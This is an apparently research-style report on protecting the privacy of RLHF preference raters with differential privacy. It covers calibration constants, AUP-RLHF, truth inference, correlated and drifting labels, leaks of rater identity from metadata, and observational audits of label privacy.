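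Yan, Li and Liu (2020), in *Private Rank Aggregation under Local Differential Privacy*, found the same effect when combining many people's rankings into one. Their method asks each person to compare K pairs of items and divides the person's ε equally among the answers. They calculated that the best K is about ε/2, or about 2 units of ε per answer, and their experiments on three real datasets and several artificial ones supported this. Directly maximising the information from each rater gives nearly the same result, about 2.2 units of ε per label. Even then, each unit of ε yields only about as much information as 0.3 of a truthful label.

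#### Tighter composition rules

If the organiser accepts a small δ, a tighter rule than simple addition allows less noise per label. Zhang and colleagues use one called advanced composition, which allows each of m releases a share of

ε / (2√(2m × ln(2/δ))).

Kairouz and colleagues proved an exact rule that allows still more. The comparison below is for 224 labels with a total of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and uses a normal approximation for the exact rule.

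| Rule | ε for each label | Truthful labels that all 224 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 0.0045 | 0.0011 |
| Advanced composition | 0.0068 | 0.0026 |
| Exact composition | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The exact rule gives the organiser 16 times as much information as simple addition, but that is still less than a fiftieth of the information in one truthful label. Beyond a few dozen labels, this fraction stays near 0.018 however many more the rater gives. For the test with 224 labels at ε = 1 each, the exact rule lowers the total ε from 224 to about 156.

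#### A limit for every method

Better randomisation would help only up to a point, because rater-level privacy limits an organiser trying to calibrate a rater as much as an adversary trying to identify them. Suppose the organiser thinks a rater is equally likely to be careful or careless. At ε = 1, no output can be more than 2.72 times as likely in one case as in the other. The organiser's best guess is therefore right at most 73% of the time, no matter how many labels the rater gives or who adds the noise.

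At ε = 4, the limit rises to 98%. A device could come close to it by marking the rater's test answers itself and sending one randomised bit for whether the rater scored above 70%. This would use a far smaller ε than the total of about 150 for sending every test answer. However, the device would need the answers to the test questions, which a determined rater could look up, and sending the rater's ordinary labels would add to the total ε.

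### Learning what the raters share

A developer who only wants an ordinary reward model can avoid learning much about any one rater. Zhang and colleagues' method, AUP-RLHF, estimates the preferences raters share while protecting each rater's entire set of labels.

Their theory assumes n raters who give m labels each, and a reward that is a weighted sum of d features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the errors in the weights are:

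| | Part of the error caused by privacy |
|---|---|
| Randomised response, upper bound for large m | d√m / (√n × ε) |
| AUP-RLHF, upper bound | d√d / (√m × n × ε) |
| Any rater-level private method, lower bound | √d / (√m × n × ε) |

Every method also has an ordinary statistical error of at least order d / √(nm). The lower bound in this table comes from the theorem. The paper's introduction has √(mn) where the theorem has √m × n, which makes the unavoidable error from privacy look √n times as large, or about 42 times for 1,800 raters. The proof supports the theorem, because it ends with a squared error of order d / (m × n² × ε²) when δ is negligible.

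Quadrupling the labels from each rater doubles the bound for randomised response and halves the bound for AUP-RLHF. Zhang and colleagues calculate that AUP-RLHF has the better bound once m√n exceeds √d. With 50 labels (m) from each of 1,800 raters (n), m√n is about 2,100, which exceeds √d even for a reward model with a million features (d), where √d is 1,000. AUP-RLHF's guarantee is still a factor of d away from the lower bound.

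#### One average per rater

At each step of training the reward model, AUP-RLHF draws a random batch of raters and computes how each of their labels would change the model, which is the label's gradient. It then averages the gradients for each rater. If all raters share the same preferences, these averages should lie close together, typically within a distance τ proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of labels per rater.

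The method then runs a noisy check on whether most of the averages are close together, and stops training if they aren't. It drops any rater whose average is near fewer than half of the others, keeps any rater whose average is near at least two thirds of them, and decides at random for those in between. Finally, it averages the remaining gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to τ, and updates the model. Ordinary user-level training bases its noise on a fixed limit on each rater's gradient, so it gets no benefit from the averages being close together.

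The comparison with randomised response is not quite fair, because AUP-RLHF needs a trusted party that holds every true label and knows which labels came from the same rater.

AUP-RLHF also assumes that all raters share one set of reward weights. If some raters really want different things, more labels will not bring their averages together. The organiser must then either accept a larger τ, and so more noise, or let the method drop the people who disagree. If a tenth of the raters consistently prefer more cautious responses, they could lose most of their influence this way.

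#### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF on writing positive film reviews, with ten labels from each of 2,500 users, and on summarising Reddit posts, with 50 labels from each of 1,800. They trained only the last layer of each reward model, then used the reward models to improve Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. AUP-RLHF did better than randomised response and two other user-level methods on both tasks.

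Rater-level protection also lowered the quality of the summaries. GPT-4 compared them with summaries from the same language model before preference training. At ε = 3, every private method won less than half of the comparisons, so preference training had made the summaries worse. At ε = 8, AUP-RLHF with Gemma-2-2B won 63%, up from 39% at ε = 3. But ε = 8 is a weak guarantee, since changing one rater's labels could make some outputs almost 3,000 times as likely.

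Zhang and colleagues also report how much noise each method added in the summary task when the total number of labels stayed the same:

| Labels per rater | AUP-RLHF, ε = 1 | User-level DP-SGD, ε = 1 | AUP-RLHF, ε = 3 | User-level DP-SGD, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 | 1.10 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 1.28 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.63 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 2.43 | 2.40 | 0.46 | 1.18 |

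They write that AUP-RLHF adds less noise at the same ε and m, which is true except at ε = 1 with 50 labels per rater, where it adds slightly more. The table also suggests a practical conflict, because for a fixed number of labels, rater-level privacy works best with many raters who give a few labels each, while calibration works best with a few raters who give many.

### Weighting raters by quality under local privacy

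Researchers who study crowdsourcing have worked on a closely related problem, called truth inference or truth discovery. A server collects answers from workers of unknown quality and has to infer both the right answers and who is reliable. The version that Sun and colleagues use for numerical answers alternates between two estimates:

- the truth for each task is the average of the workers' answers, weighted by quality
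- a worker's quality is inversely proportional to the typical distance between their answers and the estimated truths.

All workers start with equal quality, and the server repeats both steps until the figures settle.

Sun and colleagues warn that even a little noise in the answers can grow during these repetitions. A noisy answer shifts the estimated truth for one task, which changes the measured quality of everyone who did that task. Their new weights then shift the estimated truths for all their other tasks.

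Noise also directly hides the differences in quality between workers. In the paper's artificial data, answers range from 0 to 9, and half of the workers are careful (typical error 1) and half are careless (typical error 5). Laplace noise that protects one answer at ε = 1 has a typical size of 14. Even if the server knew the true answers exactly, it would measure a typical distance from the truth of 14.2 for careful workers and 15.0 for careless ones. A careful worker would then get 6% more weight than a careless one instead of five times as much, so the result would hardly differ from a plain average.

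#### Adding noise to a profile

Their remedy is the short worker profile described earlier, a method called matrix factorisation. To fit the profile, the worker's device minimises

(sum of squared prediction errors on the answered tasks) + 2 × (profile · noise),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The noise is therefore one random number per entry in the profile, however many tasks there are. The absolute values of the numbers that describe a task add up to at most 1. This limits how far one changed answer can shift the fit, so the noise only has to cover the width of the answer scale.

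Sun and colleagues give example error bounds for answers from 0 to 9 at ε = 1. If workers answer a tenth of the tasks, the bound on the average error is 14.1 for Laplace noise on each answer and 3.6 for randomised response. For matrix factorisation with 1,000 tasks and profiles of 100 numbers, the bound is 1.8, however many tasks the workers skip. In tests on artificial data, the noise from matrix factorisation never raised the average error by more than 0.5, even when workers skipped 90% of the tasks. The method also did best in most comparisons on two real datasets.

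These tests may overstate how well the method works. The server fills the task descriptions with random numbers, so they contain no information about which tasks are alike. It is hard to see how a profile could use them to predict a skipped answer. In the artificial data the true answers cluster around 0, and in both real datasets 0 is the right answer for more than 72% of tasks. Any method that fills in skipped answers with small numbers would do well on such data. The competing methods tend to fill them in with values from across the scale, which pulls the estimates towards the middle.

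The method has two further limits for calibration. Its privacy guarantee covers a single answer, so the total privacy loss for a worker who gives 70 answers could be up to 70ε. It is also designed to estimate the true answers accurately, not the workers' abilities. Wang and Xu point out that nobody had shown whether this method, or an earlier one based on randomised response, could also estimate a worker's ability.

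#### Hiding quality inside the noise

In *Towards Differentially Private Truth Discovery for Crowd Sensing Systems*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2018) have each user's device draw a variance at random, keep it secret, and add normal noise of that variance to every answer. The server then estimates the quality of each user's reports from the noisy data alone. A reliable user whose device draws a large variance gets a low weight, so the noise has little effect on the final result.

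This gives the server a weight for the reports without telling it exactly how good the rater is. A careful rater with an error variance of 1 who draws a noise variance of 24 looks the same as a careless rater with an error variance of 25 and no noise, because both have a total variance of 25. But noise can only add variance, so a rater whose reports have a total variance of 2 must be careful. The noise also averages out over many answers, so a server could still find out how strict or lenient someone is.

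#### Protecting every answer, and the reputation

Later research has tried to protect each worker's whole set of answers. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *PrivTDSI*, criticise earlier methods for giving weaker guarantees or assuming that tasks are unrelated. In their method, the server tells each worker which answers to send, and the worker adds noise only to those. The server predicts the rest by matrix factorisation that takes quality into account, then infers the true answers. Sending fewer answers leaves more ε for each, which is why Yan and colleagues ask few questions.

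*RDPP-TD* (2025) adds a worker reputation that carries over between rounds, and protects both the reputation and the data. Combining the reputation with the current round's weights improved data quality by up to 33.3% in tests on real datasets. A reputation is a kind of calibration constant, and a lasting one is especially revealing about a worker because it builds up over their whole history.

Most work on preference labels does not protect all of a rater's labels together. *PROPS* and *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* both protect one label at a time.

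### Adding noise to a rater's offset

An organiser could calculate a rater's offset from the true scores and add noise to that offset instead of randomising every label. This uses less of the rater's ε, but the outcome depends almost entirely on the unit of protection.

In the earlier example based on PRISM, true offsets have a variance of 100. The offset that Raj would fit from 20 scores has a sampling variance of 26, so its shrinkage weight is 0.79. If the reward predictions are centred, this offset is the average of the 20 scores.

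Changing one score on a 100-point scale can move that average by at most 5 points. To protect one score at ε = 1, the organiser therefore adds Laplace noise with a scale of 5, which has a variance of 50. The weight falls to

100 / (100 + 26 + 50) = 0.57.

Changing all 20 scores can move the average by the full 100 points. The Laplace noise then needs a scale of 100 and has a variance of 20,000, so the weight falls to

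100 / (100 + 26 + 20,000) = 0.005.

| What ε = 1 protects | Typical noise added to the offset | Weight on the rater's own fit | Typical error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no noise) | 0 | 0.79 | 4.6 |
| One of the 20 scores | 7 | 0.57 | 6.6 |
| All 20 scores | 141 | 0.005 | 10.0 |

Without individual calibration, the typical error is 10 points, so protecting all of a rater's scores removes almost all the benefit of calibrating. If the population average is 50 and a rater's noisy offset comes out at 30, shrinkage moves the estimate only from 50 to 49.9.

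Collecting more scores helps only with the weaker protection, which covers a single score. With 200 scores, protecting one of them adds 0.7 points of noise, and the weight is 0.97. Protecting all 200 still adds 141 points of noise, because a rater could change every score. The organiser could first limit each average to between 30 and 70, which covers about 95% of true offsets, but this raises the weight only to 0.03. Without this limit, the weight for 20 scores reaches one half only when ε is above 16, where one rater's scores can change the probability of an output by a factor of more than ten million.

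The population figures need far less noise. Across the 1,394 PRISM raters in Raj's main test, changing every score from one person moves the average offset by at most 0.07 points. The organiser can publish that average with rater-level privacy at ε = 1 and a typical error of 0.1 points. Rater-level privacy therefore leaves the population part of shrinkage usable, but not the part that describes an individual rater.

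### Keeping the constants inside a trusted party

The organiser has to add so much noise because it discloses the offset. If a trusted party calculates the constants, corrects the scores and releases only an overall result, it doesn't need to add noise to the constants. The privacy guarantee then has to cover only how much one rater can change the final result.

For example, suppose a developer wants the average quality of a model's medical answers, and the raters who choose medical topics are unusually strict. A trusted party calibrates 1,000 of these raters exactly, averages each rater's corrected scores, limits each average to between 0 and 100, and then averages the results. Replacing all of one rater's labels can change the final average by at most 0.1 points, so adding Laplace noise with a typical size of 0.14 points gives rater-level privacy at ε = 1. Releasing one rater's offset with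 the same privacy would require noise with a typical size of 141 points.

This calculation assumes that one rater's labels don't affect how the party corrects anyone else's. Raj's method violates that assumption slightly, because every estimate uses population averages and a shared reward model that depend on all the raters' labels. The party can fix this by taking the averages and the reward predictions from a separate pilot or an earlier private release. Truth inference is harder to fix, because each worker's answers affect the measured quality of everyone who did the same tasks.

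#### How much the party can release

The trusted party can publish a few results that each draw on many raters, but not a calibrated score for every response, because protecting the raters would require too much noise. Suppose ratings use a 100-point scale, each response has 25 raters, and each rater scores 20 responses. If the trusted party releases an average for each response, one rater can change 20 averages by up to 4 points each, or 80 points in total. At ε = 1, the Laplace noise added to each average would then have a standard deviation of about 113 points.

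A reward model lies between these extremes, because it has many parameters but every rater contributes to all of them. The party can correct the scores, calculate one average gradient per rater, limit that gradient's size and add noise, as in the user-level training that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison. The limit applies whatever the rater's scores are, so correcting them first adds no privacy loss as long as the correction uses only that rater's labels and figures that are already private. The same holds for giving consistent raters more weight, if the party caps the weights.

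Calibration might even reduce the noise that AUP-RLHF needs. When a reward model is trained directly on scores, a strict rater consistently pushes it in one direction and a lenient rater pushes it in the other. Removing their offsets would bring their average gradients closer together, which would allow a smaller τ, and the method would drop fewer raters for being strict. Zhang and colleagues used choices between responses, where offsets cancel, so their experiments don't test this.

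Once the reward model is private, the later stages add no privacy loss, as in Cho and Sun's method. Their guarantee covers single records, so a developer who wants to protect raters would first have to group the records by rater.

#### What the design still exposes

The trusted party holds the true labels, the links between them and every rater's constants, which is what an intruder would want. It could delete the constants after training and estimate them again when needed, but it has to keep the linked labels for as long as it wants to recalibrate. Encrypted computation could in principle replace the trusted party, but Li and colleagues rejected it for crowds of phone users because it requires heavy computation or communication. A vendor with a few thousand paid raters might handle that load more easily.

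A rater can still have a personal version of the reward model. The party publishes the private model and the population averages. The rater's device then calculates the constants from scores it has kept, and nobody else sees them.

Decisions about individual raters are harder to reconcile with this design. If a vendor uses the constants to pay bonuses to its most consistent raters, or to stop sending work to its least consistent ones, anyone who sees the payments or the work schedule can learn something about those constants, even if the vendor never publishes them.

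## Where preference data break the assumptions, and how to test for it

The privacy limits and the debiased loss are mathematically sound, but most of the calculations built on them assume that raters decide independently, keep the same habits, want the same things and leave no data except their labels. Real raters break these assumptions by talking to each other, getting tired, disagreeing and writing comments. Depending on which assumption fails, the raters lose privacy, the reward model becomes less accurate, or both.

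### Choices that anyone could guess

A small ε can't stop others from finding out what a rater chose when the text makes the choice easy to guess, though the rater might expect it to. If one response recommends treating a burn with cool water and the other recommends butter, nearly every rater picks the first, so anyone who reads the pair can guess the label without any data from the developer.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, prove that label-level privacy does not guarantee any limit below 100% on an adversary's accuracy, however small ε is. The burn example is one half of the proof, because an adversary who knows how people choose is always right when the text determines the choice.

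The other half covers an adversary who starts with no such knowledge. Suppose a dataset contains two kinds of pair, and every rater picks A in one kind and B in the other. Each rater's device randomises the label, and the developer trains a model to predict the majority report for each kind. At ε = 0.1 a device keeps the true label only 52.5% of the time, but with about 2,200 reports of each kind, the majority report matches the true label 99% of the time. The adversary runs the model on the public pairs and recovers almost every label.

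Wu and colleagues also tried this on image classifiers trained with label privacy. They ran each model on its own training images and measured the share of private labels it reproduced. At ε = 0.1, the highest shares were 96.2% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 86.9% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Both came from training methods that started with good guesses about each image's likely labels. Methods without such guesses reproduced only 14% to 23% of the labels at that ε. The successful models did about as well on new images, so they had learned to classify images rather than memorised the labels.

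Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy is the wrong measure. They propose the adversary's advantage, which is the accuracy with the trained model minus the best accuracy possible from the public text or images alone. If each label is independent of the others, this advantage is at most

1 − 2 / (1 + e^ε),

or 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 46 at ε = 1. The bound is loose for choices between two responses. An adversary who considers both choices equally likely and then sees a label randomised at ε = 1 is right 73% of the time, an advantage of 23 points.

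Their test on advertising data shows how far accuracy and advantage can differ. About 97% of people in the data did not click the advert, so a model that almost always predicts "no click" gets about 97% of the labels right. When the researchers gave clicks and non-clicks equal total weight, the attack did no better than their baseline at ε = 2 or below.

Preferences are harder to guess than digits. In the PrivDPO experiments, models trained without privacy picked the preferred response in 65% to 72% of test pairs. A stranger who reads a pair can probably do about that well, and a colleague who knows the rater's politics could do better on some topics. A developer can measure the baseline for a particular rater by training a predictor on everyone else's labels and checking how often it predicts that rater's choices correctly. The advantage is how much the released model improves on that baseline.

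Even when the advantage is small, an attacker may still be able to guess the label, but not because of the release. Dwork and Roth give the example of a smoker whose insurer could have learned about the risk from other people's data. A small advantage is also weak evidence that a rater's whole batch is safe, because the bound assumes independent labels and one person's labels share that person's tastes.

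### Raters who influence one another

Labels from different raters can also be correlated. Raters on the same project read the same guide and often ask each other for help. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that contractors on OpenAI projects seek advice in Slack channels, where many post an example and ask whether AI wrote it. Vendors have also fired contractors for using AI to do the work. Two raters who paste the same pair into the same chatbot will often give the same label, even if they have never been in contact.

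Instructions can shift many labels at once. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people with different beliefs about an AI agent's abilities produced a statistically significant change in their preferences. A sentence about the model's abilities in a rating guide could plausibly have a similar effect on everyone who reads it.

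#### How copied labels multiply ε

Suppose four colleagues copy rater X's choice on a pair, and all five devices apply randomised response at ε = 1. The adversary then has five separately randomised reports of one choice. If all five agree, they multiply the odds that X made that choice by e^5, as if X's device had randomised and reported the same label five times.

Partial copying also weakens the protection. Say each colleague copies X with probability c and otherwise picks at random. A colleague's report then matches X's true choice with probability

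1/2 + c × (2p − 1) / 2,

where p is the probability that a device keeps the true label. Adding up the evidence from X's own report and the four colleagues gives:

| Chance that each colleague copies X | Total ε for X's choice, devices at ε = 1 | Highest certainty from even odds | Device ε needed for a total of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 73% | 1 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 85% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 95% | 0.33 |
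| 100% | 5 | 99.3% | 0.2 |

At a device ε of 0.33, the developer needs about 36 labels to match one truthful label, compared with 4.7 at ε = 1. The estimate of 36 does not account for copied labels, which repeat information and so raise the number needed.

Princeton CITP's *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* describes this kind of attack on real data from Gowalla, a location-sharing network. Researchers used people's friendships to infer their locations from differentially private answers. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) traces the problem to the definition of differential privacy, which constrains only the mechanism and doesn't account for how the data arose. A mechanism can satisfy the definition and still leak a lot about one entry when the entries are correlated.

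#### No free lunch

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved in 2011 that nobody can guarantee privacy together with any usefulness without assuming something about how the data arise and what the adversary knows (as stated in Machanavajjhala's 2012 lecture notes).

Suppose a developer collects choices from 1,000 raters and announces only that most of them preferred response A. If an adversary knows that one rater, X, always sides with the majority, the announcement reveals X's choice exactly. Adding a little noise to the count hardly helps if A won easily. Almost any useful output could reveal something about X to somebody who knows a relevant fact. A developer can avoid this only by publishing nothing useful or by ruling out some such facts as implausible.

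Pufferfish privacy, which Kifer and Machanavajjhala introduced in 2012, makes the developer write the assumptions down. As *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) explains, the developer lists the secrets, the pairs of secrets that an adversary must not be able to tell apart, and a set Θ of plausible ways the data could have arisen. For every pair of secrets s and s′, every θ in Θ and every output w, the procedure M must satisfy

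e^−ε ≤ P(M = w | s, θ) / P(M = w | s′, θ) ≤ e^ε.

Ordinary differential privacy holds everyone else's labels fixed when X's label changes, but here they shift with X's according to θ. The last column of the table above is a small Pufferfish calculation in which the secrets are X's two possible choices and θ is the chance of copying.

The simpler remedy is to treat a correlated group as one person, but *Making Sense of Private Advertising* warns that the noise becomes unmanageable as the group grows. If 25 raters might all have copied one another and the developer publishes how many chose A, the Laplace noise at ε = 1 has a typical size of 35, though the count can't exceed 25. A Pufferfish procedure can use less noise when the correlation is known to be weak, but such procedures have been hard to build. In *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data*, Song, Wang and Chaudhuri (2016)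 gave the first procedure that works for any choice of secrets and assumptions, but it can be slow to compute. They also gave a faster one for cases such as measurements of one person's physical activity over time, which somewhat resemble a rater's sequence of labels.

#### Whether this counts as a failure

Defenders of differential privacy can reply that it doesn't guarantee protection against such inferences, but this reply works only if the other raters' labels didn't depend on X taking part. If five raters all followed the same guide, the other four would have given the same labels without X, and X's privacy loss from taking part is within the stated ε. If the other four copied X, then X's participation affected five labels, and the guarantee no longer holds at the stated ε. A senior rater whose answers everyone repeats in a Slack channel therefore has a stronger complaint than a rater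 who follows instructions, even though the adversary's calculation is the same in both cases.

#### The cost in accuracy

Correlated labels also contain less information than their number suggests. If any two raters' labels on a pair have a correlation of ρ, then n labels are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 25 labels are worth about 4.3, and no number of raters can be worth more than five. Randomising at ε = 1 reduces 25 independent labels to the equivalent of 5.3 truthful ones, but it reduces the correlated 25 only from 4.3 to 2.6. When raters copy each other, the noise therefore costs less accuracy while protecting them less.

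A developer can look for copying by checking whether raters who share a channel agree more often on the same pairs than raters who don't. This requires channel tags but no rater IDs. Randomised response shrinks the difference but doesn't eliminate it. If raters agree 80% of the time within a channel and 70% across channels, their reports at ε = 1 agree 56.4% and 54.3% of the time, respectively. Detecting that gap takes about 4,300 independent comparisons of each kind, which a large project could collect. The check can't detect influences that affect everyone equally, such as the guide. The developer can measure the guide's influence by giving two random groups different versions of it.

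### Judgements that don't stay the same

Calibration constants are useful only while a rater keeps the same habits. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that rating work may change those habits by altering the rater's state, including mood, attention and strain. For example, a rater who has spent weeks reading distressing conversations might start to prefer responses that offer comfort immediately.

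They write the Bradley-Terry model with a reward that depends on the state s:

P(rater in state s prefers A to B) = σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s)).

The developer doesn't see the rater's state, s, so the reward model learns from a mixture of states. Suppose A's reward is 2 higher than B's for a rested rater and 1 lower for a strained one, and half the labels come from each state. Raters choose A 88% of the time when rested and 27% when strained, or 57% overall, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.3 in favour of A.

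If such effects were independent and centred on a stable preference, they would tend to average out as more labels were collected. A consistent bias in one direction remains however many labels are collected, even if the raters never speak to each other. Poor conditions that affect a whole team at once also make the team's labels correlated.

This is a hypothesis with five predictions and a plan for testing them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no measurements of it. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate or label harmful content, and that much less is known about people who rank responses.

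#### Drift and the length of the link

Drift, whatever its cause, weakens the case for linking a rater's labels over a long period. In the earlier example, an offset estimated from 200 linked scores had a typical error of 1.6 points, compared with 4.6 for batches of 20. If the rater's true offset moves steadily by 10 points over those 200 scores, a single estimate is typically wrong by 3.3 points. If it moves by more than about 15 points, batches of 20 are more accurate as well as more private.

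To detect drift, a developer can mix the same few responses into the work at the start and end of a project and compare the scores. This makes a shift shared by many raters easy to find. With 100 raters who each score five such responses twice, and the noise found in PRISM, the average change has a typical error of about 1.5 points. For a single rater, the typical error is about 15 points, so the test is of little use for detecting an individual's drift.

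#### Raters without a settled opinion

Some ratings may not reflect a stable opinion. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no real view, and may answer differently a few months later. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such answers in PRISM and PluriHarms.

They searched for pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. This was true of 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. In PRISM, they then examined 44 inconsistent cases where the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, someone gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for help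 overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version of the request.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. They attributed 57% to raters having no real preference, as with the greeting. In another 32%, they thought the rater had formed a view on the spot and weighed different considerations each time. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer could seem balanced or evasive. The cases were selected because their scores disagreed, so the 57% doesn't apply to ratings in general. PRISM participants also saw up to four responses to their opening prompt together, so the same greeting might reasonably score lower beside a better one.

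In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Age, politics and the other traits the researchers tested predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen for it when hiring.

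It is less clear that the filtered verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. The 13-point difference could partly reflect how raters use the scale. Someone who scores nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 can hardly be inconsistent by 15 points, so filtering on consistency may favour strict raters. Before removing anyone, a developer should correct the offsets and check whether the difference remains.

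Consistency tests also miss raters who consistently judge something other than what the question intended. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may repeat their own judgements perfectly. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the question, or testing statistically whether groups interpret it differently.

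#### Testing consistency through the noise

Randomised response makes an individual consistency test almost impossible. If a rater repeats their own choice with probability s, two separately randomised reports match with probability

1/2 + (2p − 1)² × (s − 1/2).

At ε = 1, a rater who repeats 90% of their choices produces matching reports 59% of the time, and one who repeats 60% does so 52% of the time. Distinguishing them by the same standard as before, an expected gap of twice its standard error, takes about 15 repeated pairs per rater with truthful labels and about 480 with randomised labels. Every randomised repeat also adds to the rater's privacy loss. As with test questions, the rater's device could instead check the true labels itself and send one randomised bit.

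Asking raters to confirm their labels isn't a good substitute. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people compared pieces of text and failed to notice 91% of the cases where the researcher secretly swapped their choice. Raters who reviewed their stored labels would therefore probably approve many that the device or a software error had flipped.

### Disagreement that looks like noise

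Even stable, careful raters can want different things. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that standard training methods assume one set of preferences although users differ, so it isn't clear that the resulting models satisfy people even on average.

Suppose 70% of raters mildly prefer response A, with a reward gap of 1, and 30% strongly prefer response B, with a gap of 5. On average, B is better by 0.8. But a rater can't choose B more than 100% of the time, however strong the preference, so the choices barely reflect how strongly the minority prefers B. Raters pick A 51.4% of the time, and a standard reward model learns that A is slightly better.

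The debiased loss doesn't change this result, because it only recovers the 51.4% that truthful labels would have given. The choice of ε affects only how many labels this takes.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is in practice. They measure it by distortion, which is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by what the trained model achieves. Gölz and colleagues showed that distortion can grow exponentially with a parameter for how sharply people's choices follow their rewards. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse training with capped rewards in more detail and reach a more favourable verdict, stated in their subtitle, that RLHF "is a decent utilitarian aligner". Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

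#### Two camps or a thousand coin tosses

When raters split evenly on a pair, half of them may always prefer A and half always prefer B, or they may all be choosing at random. The first case might need a separate reward model for each group, while in the second the developer could drop the labels. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs the same raters to label the pair a second time.

This test works despite randomised response because it only needs an average over many raters. At ε = 1, repeated reports match 61% of the time if there are two camps and 50% if everyone chooses at random. With 1,000 raters who each repeat one pair, the typical error in this figure is about 1.6 points, small enough to tell the two cases apart easily. Each rater's device randomises twice, so the total privacy loss for that choice is 2. The developer learns that the camps exist but remains unsure which one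 a given rater belongs to.

A test on one pair can't show whether the same people agree with each other across topics, which the developer would need to know before training a separate reward model for each camp. Finding out requires linking more of each rater's labels together, and members of a small camp would be the easiest to recognise from those linked labels.

### Clues outside the label

An adversary may be able to work out which rater gave a label without using the label itself. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI's contractors choose a task from a dashboard, read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique several responses. Randomised response could protect the ratings, but not the summary, the critique, the time of day, the time spent or the choice of task.

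Written text probably reveals more about who the rater is than any other part of the data. Suppose rater X ends half of their critiques with the same phrase, and only one in 400 critiques by other people ends that way. One critique with that phrase multiplies the odds that X wrote it by 200. In a pool of 1,000 equally likely raters, the chance that X wrote it rises from 0.1% to 17%, and a second such critique by the same person raises it to 98%. A single label randomised at ε = 1 can raise the chance from 0.1% to at most 0.27%.

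Timestamps and task choices further reduce the number of raters who could have given a label. If only 40 of the 1,000 raters ever work at night, a label timestamped 3 a.m. must have come from one of those 40. When raters select their own tasks, the list of prompts a rater has opened can also identify them. The news site 404 Media, which published both of Cox's reports, saw real prompts from Project Lily but did not quote them, to protect its sources.

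Quality control relies on some of the same clues. According to Cox, contractors who check other contractors' work look for repeated words, characteristic punctuation and unusually fast completion, and are instructed to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." A vendor that deleted this information immediately would lose its main way of catching raters who use AI. Raters can't easily disguise their own style either, because the projects forbid them to use AI. The vendor could instead check the comments first, then pass on only fixed categories such as "factual error" or "too long", with dates in place of exact times. Assigning tasks at random would prevent raters from being identified by the tasks they choose.

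To measure these leaks, a developer can train a classifier to predict the rater from everything except the label, then test it on new batches. If it often succeeds, lowering ε will barely improve the raters' anonymity, and the developer should deal with the text and timestamps first. If it fails, that is weaker evidence, because a colleague may still recognise an anecdote or a turn of phrase that the classifier missed.

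### Testing what a trained model reveals

Besides testing raters and their data, a developer has to check that the software protects labels as well as it should in theory. The simplest check is to run a device's randomiser on 10,000 known labels at ε = 1 and count the flips. It should flip about 2,689 labels, with a standard deviation of 44. A device that used predictable random numbers could still pass this test, but anyone who worked out the sequence could undo every flip.

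#### Observational auditing

Testing a finished model is harder. Older audits planted records with random labels in the training data and checked whether an attacker could recover them, which takes extra engineering and can make the model worse. Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, developed a test at Meta that leaves the training data unchanged. It is a guessing game that starts after training:

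1. The auditor takes a training record and tosses a coin.
2. On heads, the auditor shows the attacker the record with its real label. On tails, the auditor replaces the label with one generated by another model, such as an earlier version of the same model.
3. The attacker, who can use the trained model, guesses whether the label is real.

If nothing leaks and the substitute labels are convincing, the attacker guesses correctly half the time. Under ε-differential privacy, the success rate can't exceed e^ε / (1 + e^ε), so a reliable success rate of 60% means that ε is at least 0.41. In tests on advertising clicks and CIFAR-10, the method detected about as much memorisation as audits that alter the training data.

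Kalemaj and colleagues explain that the audit makes the model look safer than it is if the attacker is weak, and less safe than it is if the substitute labels are poor, because the attacker can then spot them without using the trained model. Substitute labels for preferences could easily be poor, for example if the earlier model favoured long responses more than the raters did.

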